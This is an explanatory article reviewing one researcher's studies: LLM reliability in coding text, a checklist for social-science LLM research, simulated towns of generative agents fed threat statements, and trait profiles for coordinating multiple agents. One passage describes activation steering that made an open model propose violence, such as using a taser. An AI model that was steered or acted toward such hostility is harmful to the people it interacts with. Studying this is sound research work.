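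The theory built into a good questionnaire also helps ChatGPT code text. A further advantage of CCR is that a researcher can see which items produced a score. Its likely weakness is that an essay attacking chastity may also score high on the item praising chastity.

### Prompts and models that change

When Abdurahman and colleagues changed the order of the six foundations' definitions in the prompt, ChatGPT became 56% less likely to label a post as care and 62% less likely to label it as equality, but 71% more likely to choose authority and 164% more likely to choose purity. A person who has learned the definitions should give the same labels whatever their order. A psychologist comparing two studies could easily mistake such a shift for a difference between two communities. ChatGPT's questionnaire answers also changed with the prompt, and adding an introduction to the study lowered its extraversion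 score by about half a standard deviation.

Results on simpler tasks can be much more stable. Rathje and colleagues translated a prompt about emotions into Indonesian and got almost the same labels (an agreement of .95, where 1 is perfect). For sentiment, runs one day apart agreed at .93 to .99. Rathje and colleagues did not test whether this agreement would last for months, and a company can replace or withdraw its model in that time.

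Abdurahman and colleagues considered this a serious threat to reproducibility. They wrote that OpenAI kept an old version available for only three months to a year after a major update, so publishing the prompt would not help anyone who could no longer run the model. They proposed using an open model, whose weights (the numbers it has learned) researchers can download and keep. This makes results repeatable, although it does not explain why the model gave a particular answer. A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, run on an ordinary computer, scored .23 on the moral labels, about the same as ChatGPT's .22.

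### A checklist for researchers and reviewers

Abdurahman turned these concerns into practical advice the following year. Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, address both the people who run LLM studies and the reviewers who judge them. Abdurahman drafted the text with Alexander Moore, a marketing researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago. Their checklist separates what every study must do from what is merely desirable:

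| Subject | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Share code, prompts, settings and human labels, and check that the code runs | |
| Randomness | Choose a way to handle varying answers and explain it | |
| Choice of model | If the model changes, give its exact name and the query date, justify using it and discuss the limits | Repeat key findings on a stable, accessible model |
| Validation | Compare the output with human data or another standard where possible | |
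| Prompts | Test several, or justify the one used | |
| Errors | Report exclusions and check whether they favor the expected result | |
| Planning | | Preregister the methods and analysis |

Preregistration means publishing the plan before running the study. It is optional because researchers often need to improve a prompt as they go, and comparing the output with human labels can reveal many of the same problems. The checklist also covers simulated participants, so it applies to Abdurahman's later simulations of conflict between AI agents.

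To illustrate the checklist, suppose a researcher has 4,000 comments about banning phones in schools, half from supporters and half from opponents, and wants to know which side appeals more to authority. Three people label 300 randomly chosen comments. The researcher uses 100 of these to improve the prompt and saves 200 for the final test. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* recommends the same split of one third and two thirds, because testing a prompt on the comments used to improve it makes it seem more accurate than it is.

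The researcher records the model's full version name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than just "GPT-4o", and the dates of the queries. The model labels each comment five times, and the researcher uses the majority label. If the model returns an invalid label, the program retries up to three times and then drops the comment. The researcher reports how many comments were dropped and whether they came mostly from one side.

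The most important check is whether the model's error rate differs between the groups being compared. Suppose 20% of the comments on each side appeal to authority, but the model misses 10% of these appeals among supporters and 30% among opponents. It will find them in 18% of supporters' comments and 14% of opponents'. With 2,000 comments on each side, that false difference would easily pass a significance test, even if the overall F1 score was high.

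The 200 test comments might not reveal the problem. They would contain about 20 appeals to authority from each side, so a difference between two misses in one group and six in the other could be due to chance. The checklist sets no minimum sample size or F1, so the researcher has to decide whether to label more comments. Finally, the researcher shares the materials and can optionally repeat the analysis on an open model.

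Abdurahman and colleagues include a longer example about moral language in immigration debates. Its hypothetical model reaches an F1 of .85, far above any real score for moral foundations in the 2024 paper, so readers should not take that figure as typical.

The primer's procedures have aged better than its statements about what models can do. It treats GPT-4 and o1 as leading models, and gives their accuracy on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, as 10% to 20%, compared with about 80% for people. The model scores were already out of date when the primer was published in April 2025, because OpenAI's o3 had scored about 76% on ARC in December 2024. Its examples of newer versions doing worse than older ones also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They don't show how well current models perform, but they are still a good reason to test each new version on the task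 at hand.

*How Should Psychologists Use AI and Big Data?*, published in the Association for Psychological Science's *APS Observer*, includes the primer in a list of nine guides, several of them from 2026. In that piece, Kong Meng Liew, an associate editor, recommends the primer to psychologists who are unfamiliar with LLMs. All nine guides come from the association's own journal, so the list is evidence of what its editors recommend, not of how many researchers follow the checklist.

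## Simulated conflict and cooperation between AI agents

After testing whether LLMs could replace participants and research assistants, Abdurahman began building systems out of LLMs. He is first author of two papers on groups of AI agents. One uses a simulated town to study why groups fight, and the other applies a theory of how people judge one another to help AI agents work together.

### A town divided in two

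Psychologists who study conflict distinguish realistic threats (to safety, jobs and resources) from symbolic threats (to values and traditions). According to Integrated Threat Theory, both make people hostile to an outgroup (a group they don't belong to), but findings differ on which matters more. The two are hard to separate, because people who fear newcomers will take their jobs often also fear for their way of life. Researchers also can't ethically make people feel unsafe for days to see what they do.

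In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on 25 generative agents instead, simulated characters whose plans, memories, speech and actions come from an LLM. Abdurahman's co-authors included Dehghani and Nour Kteily, his host at Kellogg.

The town and its residents came from a 2023 system by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. The residents include a pub owner, a café owner and a college professor, and each has an age, a job and a personality. The program records what each agent perceives, says and does. It feeds material from this record to the LLM, which determines where the agent goes next and what it says to anyone it meets.

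The team randomly split the residents into Group A, with 12 agents, and Group B, with 13. The groups had no differences in history or culture. For three simulated days, the program kept inserting four statements into each agent's perception and memory. In the realistic-threat condition, an agent in Group A strongly felt physically and economically threatened by Group B, but felt no symbolic threat, meaning a threat to its values or traditions. In the other three conditions, the agents felt only the symbolic threat, both threats or neither. This 2×2 design can show the effect of each threat with and without the other. Agents in the no-threat condition also received four statements, all denying a threat, so the experiment compares threat with reassurance rather than with the absence of any statements.

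The team ran each condition ten times. The 40 simulations produced 527,387 actions. Another LLM, Mistral Large, labeled actions toward the other group as hostile or not. In one hostile action, an agent arrived late at a discussion, interrupted it and shouted about a plan to dismantle Group B. The team reports no comparison of these labels with human ones, although Abdurahman's own checklist includes this step where possible.

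The agents ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. In early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility or refused to produce any. The amount of violence in the town depends heavily on the choice of model, so only the differences between conditions are informative.

### What made the agents hostile

The main analysis predicts how often an agent acts with hostility in a given hour:

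log(hostile rate) = constant + 0.33R + 0.16S − 0.15(R × S) − 0.46C + other terms

R is realistic threat, S is symbolic threat, and C is the rate of non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour. The other terms cover time and earlier hostility.

The product R × S allows the effect of one threat to depend on the other. When the realistic threat is present (R = 1), the coefficient of S is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01, so the symbolic threat adds almost nothing. The realistic threat still has an effect when the symbolic one is present, with a coefficient of 0.33 − 0.15 = 0.18.

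It is harder to say how large these effects are, because the team doesn't state which number stood for "no threat". If it was 0, a realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile actions by 39%. If it was −1, the same coefficients imply an increase of 161%. The rates below are relative to the no-threat condition, which is set to 1:

| Condition | If "no threat" was 0 | If "no threat" was −1 |
|---|---|---|
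| Symbolic threat only | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| Realistic threat only | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| Both threats | 1.40 | 2.66 |

The second coding is more likely because the standard errors for both threats and their interaction are all 0.06. If the threats were coded 0 and 1, the interaction's standard error would be about 1.4 times as large as the others. The ranking is the same under either coding.

Even the larger figure leaves most of the hostility unexplained. Averaged over the three days, the correlation between the realistic-threat condition and an agent's rate of hostile actions was only .05. Hostile actions were rare, which tends to lower such correlations, but other differences between agents and runs probably affected hostility much more than the threat condition did.

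Agents were less hostile after an hour with more non-hostile contact. This supports the well-known idea in psychology that contact between groups reduces prejudice. The evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of threat, because the team assigned threats at random but the agents chose their own contacts, so some other factor may have led to both more contact and less hostility. The threats did not change the amount of contact.

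Symbolic threat raised ingroup bias, the belief that one's own group is more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind, by 0.39, compared with 0.28 for realistic threat. More biased agents were more hostile later. Hateful language rose under both threats but did not predict later hostile actions. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that symbolic threat works entirely through bias, while realistic threat also has a direct effect. Their claim about symbolic threat is too strong, because although they estimate its direct effect as zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21. That range includes effects as large as their estimate of the direct realistic one (0.17).

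Another 160 simulations varied where the agents lived and how large the groups were. In segregated towns, the program grouped agents by home location. In unequal towns, 20 agents formed the majority and five the minority. Realistic threat remained a stronger cause of hostility than symbolic threat (0.28 compared with 0.13).

In an analysis of whole towns, segregation reduced hostility (−0.95) and majority groups were more hostile (0.51). The two factors interacted positively (1.03), so hostility was concentrated in majorities, especially in segregated towns. The agents had not been told their group's size or that the town was segregated. When the team analyzed individual agents, the estimates were in the same direction but none was statistically significant, so this result is less certain than the one about threat.

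### Finding and changing threat inside the model

Running an open model also let the team examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The team wanted to know whether some direction in this space of numbers corresponded to feeling threatened.

They wrote short scenes in matched pairs. In one, activists petition to ban a group's morning chant from public transit. In its non-threatening counterpart, commuters hold up a banner honoring the group's morning meditation. The team recorded the activations at the end of 120 scenes of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

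v = average activation for threatening scenes − average for non-threatening scenes

They then scaled v to a length of 1. To score a new scene, they multiplied each of its activations by the corresponding number in v and added the results. For example, if each scene had only two activations, and threatening scenes averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), which scales to v = (1, 0). A new scene at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, because only the first number distinguishes threatening scenes from the others.

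In a test on 300 new scenes of each kind, the threatening scenes scored higher than their counterparts, by 1.25 standard deviations for symbolic threat and 2.90 for realistic threat. The model also distinguished between the two threats, and the statements used in the town shifted its activations in the expected directions.

To test whether such directions affect behavior, the team used steering, adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. They made a hostility direction from the model's own hostile and calm responses, then gave the model new situations, such as a member of Group B standing too close in line. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (friendly) to 5 (extremely hostile). The average was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 after adding the hostility direction and 1.40 after subtracting it. When someone from Group B talked through a movie, the unsteered model proposed asking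 politely for quiet, while the model steered toward hostility proposed using a taser.

The threat directions had much smaller effects. Steering toward realistic threat raised hostility from 1.31 to 1.59, and toward symbolic threat from 1.33 to 1.70. Stronger steering produced repetitive or incoherent text.

These results show that the model represents the two threats separately and that both can make it more hostile. They don't explain the main finding, that realistic threat was the stronger cause in the town. Under steering, symbolic threat raised hostility slightly more than realistic threat, and the symbolic statements lay closer to the hostility direction. Something about planning and acting over several days must have reversed the order, but the activation tests do not identify what.

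Chenxiao Yu, who worked with Abdurahman on the town's software, also led *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. Yu's team computed similar directions for moral foundations and used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into narrower features. Steering the models along either the directions or the features predictably changed their moral behavior. The team concluded that moral concepts in LLMs are only partly separate, and that this structure can arise from patterns in language alone.

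### From agents to people

Because the team assigned threats at random and repeated each condition, the experiment is good evidence about what makes these agents hostile. But Mistral Small learned from text in which frightened people often attack and offended people often complain, so an agent described as "physically threatened" may fight because that is how such stories usually continue. People may fight for the same reasons as characters in stories, but the simulation can't show this.

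In the manipulation checks, agents rated the intended threat near 7 on a seven-point scale and the other threat near 1. But they had just been told how threatened they felt, so these ratings don't settle the question.

Another objection is that the design was biased against symbolic threat, because groups called A and B have no traditions to lose. Abdurahman and colleagues reply that weak group identities should also weaken realistic threat. They also report a pilot in which the prompts stressed each group's importance and shared values. Realistic threat again had the larger coefficient (0.11, compared with 0.05), but the interaction was −0.13, so neither threat increased hostility once the other was present. The pilot therefore supports the finding that the effects of the two threats are not additive, but gives little support to the claim that realistic threat dominates.

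The 2024 critique's objection to repeated sampling applies here too. All forty runs come from one model, Mistral Small, so a small p-value means the result would probably recur in more runs of that model. The team did not preregister the study or vary the wording of the threat statements, and they acknowledge that the model probably reflects WEIRD societies.

The 2024 paper called for researchers to validate LLM results against human data. The town study's team cite it and agree that simulations need continuing validation, but say that a direct comparison isn't feasible because nobody has equally detailed records of real conflicts. They present simulation as a complement to human research, useful for experiments that would be unethical on people.

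As a partial substitute, they had agents in the same town hire one another. As in studies of humans, employers favored attractive candidates and were less likely to interview people with foreign accents, although neither effect was significant in the final hiring decisions. This makes the agents somewhat more credible as imitations of people, but it is weak evidence about conflict, because hiring bias is a different behavior and the model's training data probably included descriptions of it.

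The team proposes a better approach for future work, which is to match a simulation to a real setting, use it to predict what will happen, and compare the prediction with field data. Until someone does this, the claim that realistic threat dominates is a hypothesis about people, and it is too early to base policy on it. The team nevertheless suggests that efforts to prevent conflict should focus on reducing people's fears for their safety and livelihoods.

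### Agents that rate their partners

Abdurahman's other agent paper avoids most of this difficulty because it is about the agents themselves. Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several LLM agents, which may drift from the goal, withhold information or build on one another's mistakes. During his internship at Amazon, Abdurahman worked on a remedy drawn from social psychology. People judge one another largely on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend), and use these judgments to decide whom to trust with what.

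Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, turned this into a procedure for agents. After each interaction, an agent rates every partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and writes down the evidence:

| Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|
| Goal alignment | Ability |
| Collaboration | Reliability |
| Trustworthiness | Adaptability |
| Maliciousness | Efficiency |

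The program adds these profiles to the agent's prompt before it plans its next step. The definitions separate the two dimensions so that an agent doesn't mistake an unhelpful partner for an incompetent one. In a coding task, one agent kept producing syntax errors. Its partner rated it 1 on every competence trait but 4 on goal alignment, and the next plan assigned the work to the other two agents. The method needs no extra training.

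### Two games with scripted partners

The team first tested the method in two simple 50-round games, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model's partners were scripts with fixed probabilities of choosing the cooperative action and of carrying out their choice successfully. The comparison agents saw the same history and had instructions to reason about it, but did not write profiles.

In Stag Hunt, a hare is worth 2 points whatever the partner does. A stag is worth 5, but only if the partner also hunts it and succeeds. If the partner chooses stag with probability w (its warmth) and succeeds with probability c (its competence), hunting stag earns 5 × w × c points on average. This beats the hare only when w × c is above 0.4, so an agent has to judge both warmth and competence. Hunting stag earns about 3.6 points on average if w and c are both 0.85, but only about 0.6 if the partner is equally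 willing and succeeds just 15% of the time.

With profiles, the gap between the agents' payoffs and the best possible payoffs fell from 65% to 15%. The agents' errors without profiles had mostly been about warmth. Their F1 score for recognizing cooperative partners rose from .52 to .81, while their score for competence barely changed (.85 to .86).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap fell from 135% for agents without profiles to 78% for agents with them. This is a 42% reduction, the figure in the paper's introduction, although the abstract gives 45%. The gap can exceed 100% because the payoffs are mostly losses. If the best strategy lost 100 points, agents without profiles would lose 235 and agents with profiles would lose 178.

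The team's version of this game provides little evidence about cooperation. In the usual repeated game, a player has a reason to cooperate because the partner may retaliate later. Here, the partners followed scripts that never responded to the agent's moves. With the payoffs the team chose, the best move was always to testify against a competent partner and stay silent with an incompetent one, so the agents needed to judge only a partner's competence, not how cooperative it was.

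Profiles remained useful after the team stopped updating them, and profiles from one game often helped in the other. In one test, however, the scripted partners switched character after 25 rounds. In Stag Hunt, agents with profiles were then worse at recognizing the partner's new level of competence (.59, compared with .71 without profiles) and moved further from the best payoff. Some kept proposing joint hunts for several rounds after the partner had stopped cooperating.

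### Larger team tasks

The team then used MultiAgentBench, a set of more realistic group tasks. Agents wrote code, drafted research proposals, bargained over a product and played Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. The table shows task scores averaged over 100 runs, with each model writing its own profiles:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, without profiles | With profiles | Qwen3-8B, without profiles | With profiles |
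|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 25.3 | 29.5 | 43.3 | 55.8 |
| Bargaining | 57.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Coding, working as peers | 51.2 | 53.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Coding, with a central planner | 45.8 | 50.7 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| Research | 69.8 | 68.3 | 62.8 | 70.0 |

Abdurahman and colleagues report gains of 3% to 29%, but this range excludes the cases in which profiles didn't help. Scores fell slightly in three of the ten comparisons above. Coordination ratings, which GPT-4o assigned, improved more consistently but dropped from 77.5 to 70.1 when GPT-4o-mini agents bargained.

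The quality of the profiles seems to explain much of this. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone favorably, which made its profiles of little use in choosing between partners. When both models assessed a seller that kept repeating the same price, Qwen gave it 2 for both adaptability and collaboration, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 4 for each. When GPT-4o-mini agents received Qwen's profiles instead of their own, their Werewolf score rose to 36.5, 44% higher than with no profiles. Qwen agents that received GPT-4o-mini's profiles did worse at bargaining than with none (55.7).

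GPT-4o-mini's profiles increased the amount of text in bargaining without improving the score. This is the best evidence against the explanation that agents improved because they had more text to work with. That explanation was possible because profiles led agents to communicate more, and token use roughly doubled in research and in coding among peers.

The main tests used only two small models, and stronger ones may need less help. In preliminary tests with OpenAI's o3, villagers won 99% of Werewolf games without written profiles and 97% with them, though their coordination score rose from 82.1 to 84.9. In coding, the task score was about one point higher with profiles, but coordination fell from 85.2 to 81.3. Since o3 is no longer a recent model, these results suggest that profiles will help today's best agents mainly on much harder tasks, if at all.
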